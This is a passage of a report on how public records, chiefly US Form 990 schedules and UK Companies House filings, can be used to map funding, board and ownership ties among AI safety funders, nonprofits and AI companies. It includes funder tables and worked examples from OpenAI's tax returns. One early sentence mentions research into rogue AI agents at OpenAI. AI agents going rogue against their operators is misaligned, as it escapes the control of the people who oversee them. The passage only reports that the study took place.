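# Public data sources for mapping ties among AI safety funders, nonprofits and labs

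## The ties in question and the records that could show them

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Companies that build AI do some of it. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits that depend on grants, and a few large funders supply most of that money. The nonprofits study and test the companies' models and sometimes criticise them in public, so people on several sides have reason to ask who funds whom.

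In autumn 2026, some journalists described AI safety funders, nonprofits and companies as connected. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reports that allies of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, back organisations that warn about AI's harms. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) describes a "sprawling network" of political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) covers a narrower link between Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit it funds that investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI. Outsiders who want to check these accounts have to use public records.

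### What makes a network

*On Network Theory* (Borgatti and Halgin, 2011) defines a network as a set of actors, or nodes, and a set of ties of a specified type that link them. In mapping AI safety, a tie is a recorded link between two people or organisations, such as a grant, a shared board member, a shareholding or a co-written paper. Ties that share an end point form paths, so two nodes with no direct tie may still be linked indirectly through a third. The nodes form "one connected network", or a single component, when each can reach every other along some path.

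A funder and its hundred grantees form a connected component of 101 organisations even if no grantee has heard of any other. Whether AI safety bodies are connected therefore depends a good deal on which ties the person drawing the map includes. Borgatti and Halgin argue that networks have no natural boundaries, and that the researcher defines the network by choosing the nodes and the type of tie. That choice should depend on the question the map is meant to answer.

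Two studies of AI safety research show how far such choices can differ. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal review. They filtered the papers by safety or ethics keywords and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their author network included only the 4,564 people, about 22 percent, who had more than one paper. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) worked partly from a list of organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, the Center for AI Safety and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Even if neither collection contains an error, a company researcher who never submits to conferences could be missing from the first and present in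 the second.

### Five kinds of tie

A grant is a single event with a date, an amount and a direction. Employment, board membership and share ownership continue over time, so a map that ignores their start and end dates will link people who never overlapped. A co-authored paper has a date, but its co-authors may have worked together for years before and after it.

The map should include ownership as well as grants because shares can fund grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that recently began funding safety work, owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

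Grants and shareholdings link two parties directly, but records of directors and co-authors only show who sits on which board or wrote which paper. From these, the analyst infers a tie between two boards that share a director or two authors who share a paper. Borgatti and Halgin's *Analyzing Affiliation Networks* gives two justifications for this inference. People who sit on the same board have the chance to form a relationship, and people who already have one tend to join the same things. The data is also practical to use because an outsider can collect it from government records or newspapers without access to the people concerned. But both justifications weaken as the group grows. Two of three hundred authors on a technical report may never have met, whereas five directors of a small charity certainly know each other.

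Raw counts also mislead because busy people share more of everything. One correction is the Jaccard coefficient. If two researchers wrote *a* papers together, and *b* and *c* papers respectively without each other, the coefficient is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*). Two people with three papers each, all of them joint, score 3/3, or 1. Two people with fourteen papers each, three of them joint, score 3/25, or 0.12. Both pairs share three papers, but the first pair is closer.

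### How money travels between legal entities

Official records describe legal entities, which are organizations that exist in law and file their own records. Many AI safety projects are not legal entities, and money often reaches them in stages. An invented example shows these stages.

Dunn, an engineer, puts $1 million into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity, in this case Fernhill Giving. The IRS (the US tax authority) explains that the charity then has legal control of the money, and the donor can only advise on where it goes. Dunn recommends giving $400,000 to Gauge, a group of three people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Gauge is not a legal entity, so Fernhill pays the money to Gauge's fiscal sponsor, a second charity called Oxbow Support that holds it on Gauge's behalf.

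Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two most common arrangements. Under Model A, the sponsor absorbs the project, so Gauge's staff become Oxbow's employees and Gauge's assets belong to Oxbow. Under Model C, the project remains a separate organisation and the sponsor funds it with formal grants. Ashgro, a real sponsor that specialises in AI safety, generally uses Model A. One reason projects want a sponsor, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*, is that donor-advised funds and private foundations commonly require their grants to go to public charities. Ashgro typically takes 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue. If Oxbow took 8 percent, Gauge would have $368,000 to spend.

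Under Model A, the law recognises only one grant in this example, $400,000 from Fernhill to Oxbow. Dunn chose the recipient and Gauge does the work, but neither is a party to the grant. A map of legal entities would link the two administrators, Fernhill and Oxbow, and a sponsor that hosts many projects would look like the centre of the field.

Suppose Gauge then gives $20,000 of its money to a student for a related experiment. This is called regranting, which means passing on money received from one funder to other recipients. The grants now add up to $420,000, although only $400,000 left Dunn's account.

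Some funders routinely regrant. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives experts in AI safety independent budgets of $100,000 or more, from which they typically make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*. In August 2023 four people used such budgets to give a combined $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and *Regranting in 2026* links the merger to a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Someone tracing that history has to look for the same team under two names and in the records of two very different funders.

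AI companies' money can also pass through an intermediary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn paid into the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, at first ran the fund for the Forum.

### Records the law compels and records a body chooses to publish

US tax-exempt organisations must let the public inspect their annual return, usually Form 990, and its schedules for three years. UK companies must name their directors and anyone who controls them, usually through more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. The law sets what these filings must contain, so they can be compared across organisations, and leaving out a required item breaks a rule.

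The law also determines what the records omit. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, a charity need not disclose any contributor's name or address unless it is a private foundation. Fernhill can therefore withhold Dunn's name, and Oxbow can withhold Fernhill's, though Fernhill's own return should list its grant to Oxbow.

Organizations and researchers voluntarily publish grant lists, press announcements and the author details on research papers. These sources often include information that tax returns lack, such as a project's name or the reason for a grant. In January 2026, the research group FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in funding commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It named its principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, although IRS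 disclosure rules did not require it to.

An organisation can delay, revise or withhold anything it publishes voluntarily. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Coefficient Giving's public database also lacks some of its largest grants. If a complete tax return lists no grant to an organisation, that is fair evidence that the filer made no substantial grant to it directly. A missing entry in a voluntary list is much weaker evidence.

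### The main funders and their recipients

The best current overview of who gives how much is a voluntary publication, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It dates from the summer of 2026, is updated regularly, and covers thirteen funders, including Manifund. Its figures on 1 November were as follows:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
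| Coefficient Giving | Called Open Philanthropy until November 2025; mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money | $409m | $1bn | Planned spending on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | Estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30m | $100m | Its stated maximum |
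| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with UK and Swedish bodies | no figure | $100m | Job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Recommends grants that Jaan Tallinn and others pay | $35m | $64m | Main 2026 grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several funders | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m | Private communications |
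| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11m | Totals to date, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Programme of a Berlin foundation | no figure | about $10m | €50m pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | Funding platform with regrantors | $6m | $8m | Total to date, extended to a full year |
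| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2m (LTFF) | $4m | Mainly what the LTFF had left |

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70 percent of the money listed for 2025 and a little over half of what the funders expect to give in 2026. Few other figures in the table are as firm. The 2025 figure for AISTOF matches an estimate in Trace, Manifund's grants database. Trace combines tax returns, funders' lists and recipients' disclosures with Manifund's own guesses for funders that do not report. It itemises only 9 percent of the $47 million it attributes to AISTOF over the years. Forecasts have also changed a lot within a few months. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reached a forecast of about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the first-half rise in a running total on Longview's website. The November figure is $200 million. The forecast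 for SFF rose from $30 million to $64 million after the fund published its recommendations.

The table also mixes organisations that give money with those that advise on it. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants, and SFF and Lightcone Commons organise decisions about money that other people pay out. Tax returns and company registers will usually list someone else as the payer for these three.

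Some money is counted in two rows. The LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it closed in August 2026, and about $2.8 million of that was to go to existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which has its own row. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, whose total for that year was only about $5.9 million. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants itself. Manifund thinks such repeats should not change the overall picture. That seems right for the totals, given the size of Coefficient Giving, but the repeats matter more for a map of ties because a single donation can appear as support from two separate funders.

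Four main kinds of organisation receive funding. Evaluators, such as Apollo Research, test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Research groups, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, look for ways to make AI systems safer. Policy groups, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, study and propose rules. AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build the models. They receive far more investment than grant money, and they pay for some safety work themselves.

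No single register covers all of these bodies. Macroscopic is Swiss and the GTR fund belongs to a German charitable company, so a grant from either to a US charity would normally appear in US tax records only in the recipient's filings, where the law lets the recipient withhold the donor's name. Before using any record to map a tie, one therefore needs to establish what it shows, what it leaves out, and how we know.

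## US tax returns: grants paid, board members and related organisations

Most US tax-exempt organisations file Form 990 with the IRS every year. Most of the form covers where their money came from, how they spent it and who was in charge. The IRS's *About Form 990, Return of Organization Exempt from Income Tax* lists sixteen schedules that can accompany it. Someone mapping ties needs four of them: Schedule I for grants within the United States, Schedule F for activities abroad, Schedule L for dealings with insiders and Schedule R for related organisations. Part VII of the form itself lists directors and the best-paid staff.

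### Who files, and when outsiders can read it

The form an organisation files depends on its size. *Openai Inc*, a page in Nonprofit Explorer, the news organisation ProPublica's free database, lists the thresholds. Organisations with at least $200,000 in revenue or $500,000 in assets file the full Form 990. Smaller ones can file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ, and those with less than $50,000 in revenue need only send an electronic postcard confirming that they still exist. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, file Form 990-PF whatever their size. Schedules I, F and R accompany only the full form. A newly founded research group may therefore file only a postcard, and a project inside a fiscal sponsor does not file at all.

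The IRS publishes electronically filed returns in bulk as machine-readable XML. It also used to keep a copy on Amazon's servers, but CPA Practice Advisor (2021) reported that updates there would end on 31 December 2021, so software that still reads the Amazon files misses returns published since then. The IRS later added data dictionaries, annotated forms and simplified technical guides for non-programmers, according to NSTP's *Tax Exempt Organization Search (TEOS) Webpage Improvements*, a notice from a tax preparers' association.

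Nonprofit Explorer is easier for looking up a single organisation. It offers PDFs, XML files and an interface for automated queries, but its summary pages show only part of each return. OpenAI's page, for instance, lists the directors and their pay for every year since 2016 but omits grants, which are in the full filings.

A nonprofit's tax return for a calendar year is due on 15 May of the following year, but filers can take an automatic six-month extension. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, tends to use it. It submitted its Schedule R for 2021, *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), on 15 November 2022. Sam Altman signed its 2024 return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on 17 November 2025, the first working day after the extended deadline. A grant the nonprofit paid in January 2024 was therefore missing from the tax record for about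 22 months, and one paid in the last week of December was missing for more than ten. Schedule I has no field for the date of a grant, so readers can learn only the year it was paid.

The IRS then needs time to process and post the filings. It groups its bulk files by month and splits the large ones. Most months of 2025 fit in one file, but May took two and November took four, which suggests that many organisations file just before their deadlines. A map drawn in December 2026 will have good coverage of 2024 and patchy coverage of 2025. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give this year will mostly appear in tax records in the second half of 2027.

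Anyone who needs a return before the bulk release can ask the organisation for a copy. The OpenAI Foundation's return for 2025 became news on 1 December 2026 because the New York Times had obtained a copy, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### Part VII: directors and senior staff

Part VII must list every director, trustee and officer who served during the year, paid or unpaid. It must also list key employees, up to five other employees who earned more than $100,000, and certain former insiders who still receive money. A separate column shows pay from related organisations. For a research nonprofit with sixty staff, the list might cover the whole board and fewer than ten of the researchers. Another table names the five best-paid contractors above $100,000, which occasionally reveals that one nonprofit hired another.

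OpenAI's nine returns on ProPublica show how a board changes. The table below counts people whose listed title includes a board seat.

| Return for | Directors | New on the list | Gone since the previous return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | Sam Altman, Chris Clark, Elon Musk | |
| 2017 | 5 | Greg Brockman, Holden Karnofsky | |
| 2018 | 7 | Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Sue Yoon | Clark (still an officer) |
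| 2019 | 7 | Reid Hoffman | Musk |
| 2020 | 7 | Shivon Zilis | Yoon |
| 2021 | 9 | Will Hurd, Helen Toner | |
| 2022 | 9 | Ilya Sutskever | Karnofsky |
| 2023 | 11 | Lawrence Summers, Bret Taylor | |
| 2024 | 9 | Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | Brockman, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner, Zilis |

Karnofsky's entries matter most for a map of AI safety funding because he helped to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest safety funder, while he sat on the board of OpenAI, a leading AI company. Five consecutive returns record his board seat but not his job at Open Philanthropy, because Part VII gives only a person's title at the organisation that files. An analyst has to find his employer in another source. Two filers that list the same director are easier to link, provided that the names match and refer to the same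 person.

OpenAI's nonprofit tax returns also list some former employees. The 2018 return lists Dario Amodei as research director with $384,167 in pay, and the 2019 return lists Christopher Olah with $286,073 from the nonprofit and $133,485 from related companies. Both later co-founded Anthropic. Staff entries disappeared as OpenAI's for-profit companies took over the payroll, and the returns for 2023 and 2024 list only directors and officers.

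Titles alone don't reliably show who sat on a board. Amodei's "research director" was a job, and a program that searched the title field for "Dir" would wrongly list him as a board member. Sutskever had the same title until 2021 and could have held a board seat at the same time. The form has tick boxes that distinguish directors from employees, but ProPublica's summary shows only the titles. Name fields can also contain extra text. One entry for 2018 reads "Elon Musk Resigned 22118" because OpenAI typed the date of his departure, 21 February 2018, into the name field.

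That entry also shows that someone who left in February still counts for the whole year. The effect is much larger in 2023. Linking each of the eleven directors on that list to all the others gives 55 ties, but at least six of those pairs never served together. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and when he returned days later, Taylor and Summers joined the board as Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it. OpenAI marked ten of the eleven names with a pointer to Schedule O, the attachment for explanations, and analysts should read those notes before drawing ties.

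The pay columns can show a tie that the board list does not. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit paid its directors nothing, but related companies paid all nine, from $53,494 for Kolter to $143,702 for Summers. OpenAI counted eight of the nine as independent. IRS rules allow this because a reasonable fee for serving on a board does not end a director's independence.

### Schedule I: grants within the United States

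A public charity names its US grantees on Schedule I. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), it must list each domestic organisation or government body that received more than $5,000 from it in total during the year, so three gifts of $2,000 to the same group must be listed. Each line gives the recipient's legal name, address and employer identification number (EIN, a nine-digit tax number), along with the amount and purpose of the grant.

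OpenAI's schedule for 2024 has 22 lines. Eight of them read as follows:

| Recipient as listed | Cash grant | Purpose as listed |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 | Superalignment Research Grant |
| UC Berkeley | $950,000 | Superalignment Research Grant |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 | Superalignment Research Grant |
| University of Michigan | $102,000 | Superalignment Research Grant |
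| University of Michigan | $170,000 | Superalignment Research Grant |
| Center for AI Safety Inc | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI Safety |
| Meridian Prime Inc | $1,000,000 | AI Safety Fund |
| Turnio PBC | $500,000 | LLMs for Education/Health/Economics |

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's word for keeping control of AI systems much more capable than people. Fourteen of the 22 lines list it as the purpose, and they total $4,927,000. Including those to the Center for AI Safety and the AI Safety Fund, safety grants come to about $6.3 million of the $7.6 million total, or 82 percent. OpenAI's nonprofit was therefore paying for safety research in 2024, before the "resilience" grants it was finalising in June 2026.

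OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022 shows $363,333 in grants. The total rose to $2.6 million in 2023, $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, when the grants went to more than 200 organisations. Manifund's table of safety funders lists OpenAI's foundation at $0 for 2025. Both figures may be right, because the tax return covers grants for every purpose and Manifund counts only AI safety. The purpose column of the new Schedule I should show whether they are.

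The $1 million grant for the AI Safety Fund shows why that column matters. OpenAI's return lists the recipient as Meridian Prime Inc, at an address in Brooklyn. It doesn't name the Frontier Model Forum, whose fund this is, or the Meridian Institute, which first ran it. The similar names suggest that Meridian Prime is an affiliate of the Institute, but Schedule I has no field for a recipient's ties to other organisations. A program that read only names and amounts would link the grant only to an obscure Brooklyn nonprofit. Another recipient, Turnio, is a company. Charities can make grants to businesses as long as the purpose is charitable.

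Schedule I does not name the recipients of several kinds of support. For AI safety, the largest gap is grants to individuals, because some funders mainly support individual researchers. Filers report these grants by type, with the number of recipients and the total amount. A charity that paid 80 people to study AI risk could report them on one line as "research stipends", with 80 recipients and a total of $4 million. The schedule also leaves out salaries and payments to contractors for services to the filer. For example, a nonprofit's payment to an evaluator for testing a model counts as a purchase rather than a grant.

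Projects inside a fiscal sponsor can also be missing from Schedule I, because the IRS tells filers to leave out money for affiliates that are not separate legal entities. In the earlier example, the sponsor Oxbow would leave its spending on Gauge out of its Schedule I. Fernhill's Schedule I would name Gauge only if Fernhill chose to write it in the purpose column.

On 23 April 2026 the Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding* set out a plan to revise Form 990's questions on fiscal sponsorship and on government grants and contracts. The department called sponsorship lawful but pointed to concerns in Congress that some arrangements obscure who operates a project and who controls its money. If the new questions asked for the name of each sponsored project, they would fill one of the worst gaps in the US record for AI safety. However,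 EY's *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency* (2026) notes that the announcement contains no specific questions. The Treasury must first publish proposed regulations and take comments, and Covington's *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990* (2026) says it is difficult to predict how long the revision will take.

The next returns will probably contain much the same information as the last. A July draft of the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026), which applies from tax year 2026, keeps the $5,000 threshold and the rule on individuals and has no question about sponsored projects. Its main addition concerns contributions to Trump accounts, a type of savings account for children. A separate IRS proposal would make nonprofits disclose their leaders' convictions for fraud or terrorism, according to CBS News' *IRS proposal would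 force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions*. This would add information about people already listed on the form but would not reveal new ties.

### When a grant covers several years

Large AI safety grants often run for two or three years, and funders can report identical grants differently. A funder that uses cash accounting reports payments as it makes them. One that uses accrual accounting records a grant when it promises the money, so it reports the whole grant in the first year, at present value (future payments discounted to what they are worth today).

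Suppose a charity promises a research group $3 million in three yearly payments of $1 million, starting now, and uses a discount rate of 5 percent. The present value is

$1,000,000 + $1,000,000/1.05 + $1,000,000/1.05² = $2,859,410.

The funder's Schedule I for the first year lists $2,859,410, the present value of three yearly payments of $1 million. The present value of the later payments rises as they come closer, and the funder reports increases of $92,971 in the second year and $47,619 in the third. The three entries add up to exactly $3 million. A reader who took them at face value would see one big grant and two small ones, or might think that the funder had nearly dropped the group.

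Comparing funders reliably requires checking Part XII of each return for the filer's accounting method and adding up several years of grants. Even then, some payments remain ambiguous. OpenAI's $333,333 for the Center for AI Safety looks like a third of $1 million, but the grant schedule does not show whether OpenAI had promised two more payments.

### Schedule F and the foundations' own form

Grants to foreign organisations and individuals belong on Schedule F, as does money that a charity gives a US organisation to pass on to a designated foreign recipient. If a US charity sends $500,000 to a US intermediary for a particular research group in London, neither the intermediary nor the group will appear on the charity's Schedule I.

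On Schedule F, filers usually give the region, purpose and amount of a grant to a foreign organisation but leave the recipient's name blank. A $500,000 research grant to a London organisation would appear as $500,000 for research in Europe. Two of the best-known AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, began in Britain, so a map built only from Schedule I, which covers domestic grants, will make the field look more American than it is. The analyst can sometimes identify a foreign recipient by comparing the amount with the funder's announcements or the accounts of likely grantees.

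Private foundations disclose much more. On Form 990-PF they list every grant, with no $5,000 threshold, and give the recipient's name and address and the grant's purpose, even for foreign organisations and individuals. They separately list grants approved but not yet paid, so a commitment can appear a year or more before the money moves. The form also names the foundation's directors and lists its investments. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, files Form 990-PF, so part of the money behind Coefficient Giving is unusually visible in tax records. If the couple gives through a donor-advised fund instead, the grant appears on the return of the charity that holds the account, among thousands of grants recommended by other donors.

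### Schedule L: dealings with insiders

Schedule L covers loans, grants and business deals between an organisation and the people close to it, whom the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule L (Form 990)* (2023) call "interested persons". These include directors, officers, key employees, the founder and larger donors, together with their families and any entity in which these people hold 35 percent control. For grants, they also include members of the committee that selects recipients.

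Filers must report loans and grants to interested persons on Schedule L, whatever the amount. They must report business deals with an interested person if payments to that person totaled more than $100,000 in the year, or if a single transaction exceeded $10,000 or 1 percent of the filer's revenue, whichever is greater. For example, a nonprofit with revenue of $3 million must report a $50,000 payment to a consulting firm that one of its directors owns, because its threshold for a single deal is $30,000. If its revenue were $20 million, the threshold would be $200,000 and it would not have to report the payment. Filers must also report pay to a director's relative if it exceeds $10,000.

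Schedule L leaves out most of the ties of interest in AI safety. A 501(c)(3) organisation, the ordinary type of US charity, does not count as an interested person, so filers omit grants to it. If someone sits on the boards of both a funder and a charity it supports, the grant between them does not appear on the schedule. OpenAI's 2024 return contains mild examples. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon, which received $950,000, and Summers was a professor at Harvard, which received $518,000. OpenAI answered "No" to every Schedule L question that year, as the rules allow. Universities employ thousands of people, and nothing in the return suggests that either man was involved in the grants. But because a "No" does not rule out such overlaps, an analyst has to look for them by comparing Part VII with Schedule I.

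Two other rules limit what Schedule L reveals. If a person counts as an insider only because of a donation, the filer writes "substantial contributor" in place of the name. A filer also needs to make only a reasonable effort to find reportable deals, such as sending insiders a yearly questionnaire, and it has met that duty even if someone wrongly replies that they have no connection to a grantee. Schedule L is therefore useful mainly when it contains an entry. ProPublica flags "conflict of interest transactions" in OpenAI's returns for 2016 and 2017, and the details are in the full filings.

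### Schedule R: related organisations

Schedule R shows which legal entities belong to the same group. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* page explains that a filer gives each related organisation's name, address, tax number, main activity and direct controlling entity. For companies and partnerships, the filer should also give its percentage ownership and its share of their income and assets.

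OpenAI listed thirteen related entities on its Schedule R for 2024. The schedule also names the entity that controls each one, so a reader can reconstruct the group's structure. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI GP LLC, a company with no separate existence for tax purposes. OpenAI GP LLC controlled OpenAI LLC and three partnerships: OpenAI Holdings LLC, OpenAI Global LLC and Aestas LLC. OpenAI LLC controlled seven companies, including OpenAI UK Ltd, OpenAI Ireland Limited and a Toronto company called Summerlight Technologies Ltd. OpenAI Holdings LLC controlled the remaining entity, OAI Corporation. An analyst can use Schedule R to identify companies such as Aestas and Summerlight, whose names don't suggest a link to OpenAI, and to avoid treating a payment between two OpenAI companies as a tie between independent organisations.

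The ownership columns are much less helpful because OpenAI left the percentages blank for all twelve companies and partnerships, along with its share of their income and assets. In a note, OpenAI says the nonprofit had a small investment interest and a right to all profits above a cap on what investors and employees could receive, but it gives no figures. The return lists the charity's total assets as $14.7 million, although the charity controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

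"Control" can have different meanings within one return. OpenAI answered "No" to the question of whether it had a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code, but in Schedule O it described how it maintained control of its for-profit subsidiaries. Both statements can be true, because section 512(b)(13) defines control as owning more than half of a company's shares or of a partnership's profits or capital, whereas the nonprofit controlled the partnerships through OpenAI GP LLC, which managed them.

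The schedule was also out of date when it appeared. OpenAI had completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025, three weeks before Altman signed the return. The main operating company had become OpenAI Group PBC, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but the 2024 schedule lists no entity of that name. The 2025 return is the first to value the foundation's holdings, at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Tax returns therefore did not show the charity's change from $14 million to $167 billion until the end of 2026.

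Schedule R covers the filer's subsidiaries and sister organisations. "Related" generally requires control, so a nonprofit with a 5 percent stake in an AI company would not normally have to list that company there. The schedule also does not list the outside investors in OpenAI's companies.

### Errors in the returns

An officer signs Form 990 under penalty of perjury, but the IRS does not check each line before it publishes a return, and an outside auditor may not have reviewed the figures. For example, OpenAI reported that its 2024 accounts were not independently audited, either for the nonprofit alone or for the wider group.

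Readers can check some figures in a return against others in the same return. In OpenAI's return, the 22 grants add up to $7,610,333, which matches the total on the summary page and in the statement of expenses. The directors' and officers' pay from related companies adds up to the stated total of $1,551,673.

The descriptive fields are worse. OpenAI listed the University of Michigan on two lines, although the instructions are to use one line per recipient with the year's total, in this case $272,000. It then counted 21 charities and one other organisation, when there were only 20 different charities. It gave the University of Virginia the postcode 54600. Postcodes in Charlottesville, where the university is, begin with 229, and 54600 is the first five digits of the university's tax number, so someone probably copied the wrong field. For Washington University in St. Louis, it entered the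 city as "Missouri". It entered the University of California as "UC Berkeley", though the field is for the full legal name.

These slips matter to a program that identifies organisations by name and address, or that counts each line as a separate tie, but they don't change who received money or how much. The tax number is a safer identifier, and it stays the same when an organisation changes its name. OpenAI filed its 2024 return as "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc", and ProPublica still uses the old name, but both give the number 81-0861541. A single return cannot provide an error rate for Form 990 as a whole, and a small nonprofit without professional accountants may well make more errors than OpenAI.

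Omissions are harder to spot than typing errors. Besides leaving percentages blank on Schedule R, OpenAI stated on Schedule J, which covers pay, that three people listed in Part VII had received a form of equity from a related organisation. The form asks for names and amounts, but OpenAI gave only the number of people. An analyst can't tell from a blank or vague answer whether a tie exists or how large it is.

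Websites that reprocess the returns can add their own errors. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page for grant seekers, dates OpenAI's $950,000 awards to Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley to 2025. They belong to the 2024 return, and Kindora may have mistaken the filing year for the grant year. ProPublica warns that its pages may not reflect amended returns. Its extract for 2019 also shows wages of minus $1,264,221 for OpenAI's ordinary staff, although the nonprofit paid several of them six-figure salaries that year. The negative figure must be an accounting adjustment, perhaps connected with the move of staff to the new for-profit company, and anyone adding up wages across the sector would include it without noticing.

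## UK company and charity registers: directors, controllers and accounts

Google DeepMind and many AI safety nonprofits operate in Britain through companies that file with Companies House, the government registrar. Anyone can read the filings online for free. The filings contain more information about people than US tax returns do, but less about grants. A UK company must report a new director within 14 days and include their month and year of birth, while a US nonprofit can take almost two years and gives only a name and title. But UK company law does not require companies to list the grants they make or name their donors.

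### What a company files

A director's public entry gives their name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, occupation, correspondence address and date of appointment. For DeepMind Holdings Limited, one of Google DeepMind's UK companies, Companies House lists Kenneth Hohee Yi, an American attorney born in January 1970 who joined the board on 30 August 2019. Former directors stay listed with the date they left. The occupation field rarely names an employer, so a funder's programme officer who sits on a grantee's board might appear only as "researcher".

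Every company files a confirmation statement at least once a year to say its details are up to date. If the company has shareholders, the first statement lists them all, and later ones need to list them only if something has changed. DeepMind Technologies, the main DeepMind company, filed one in September 2025 "with no updates", according to CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, a page on a commercial site that repackages the register. To find the shareholders, a reader has to go back through earlier statements, most of which are PDFs that a program cannot easily read.

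Investors can also buy and sell shares between lists. Companies House holds six notices of new DeepMind shares issued between February 2012 and December 2013, which give the number of shares and the price but not the buyers. The full shareholder lists from that period show who held shares as of 23 September 2012 and 23 September 2013. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so an investor who first bought shares on 2 December 2013 and sold them to Google would be on neither list. The company's own register of members would show the investor. Outsiders can ask to inspect that register for a fee, but they must give a reason, and the company can ask a court to let it refuse.

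Companies used to have to keep their own registers of directors and controllers. DLA Piper's *identity verification and other company law aspects of the economic crime* (2025) explains that this duty ended on 18 November 2025, so the law now requires only the records at Companies House.

### Following one director across companies

Each director's name on the Companies House website links to a list of that person's other appointments, past and present. An analyst can map shared directors by collecting a company's directors, opening each one's list of appointments and repeating the process for the companies found there. A program can do this through the free Companies House API, which allows up to 600 requests every five minutes, so collecting the data for a few hundred organisations takes less than an hour.

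Companies House also publishes free bulk files of basic company data, controllers and electronically filed accounts. These files don't include directors, so most people collect them through the interface. The basic company file covers only live companies, so a map built from it will miss ties that ran through dissolved companies.

The lists of appointments are incomplete. Companies House groups appointments when the personal details match, so someone who registers with a middle name at one company and without it at another can end up with two lists. The analyst then has to search by name and compare months of birth.

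If two director records share a name and a month and year of birth, that is strong evidence that they belong to the same person when the name is unusual, but weak evidence when it is common. If directors' birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years, there would be 600 possible months, and two unrelated people with the same name would have about a 1 in 600 chance of sharing one. But 100 directors called John Smith would form 4,950 pairs, and about eight of those would match by chance.

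Identity checks became compulsory in November 2025 and could eventually help. Companies House (2025) said then that they would make it easier to link multiple directorships to one person. Everyone who passes the check receives a personal code and must supply it separately for each role. But the code is private, so only the registrar can use it to connect a person's roles.

### Controllers and the 25 percent threshold

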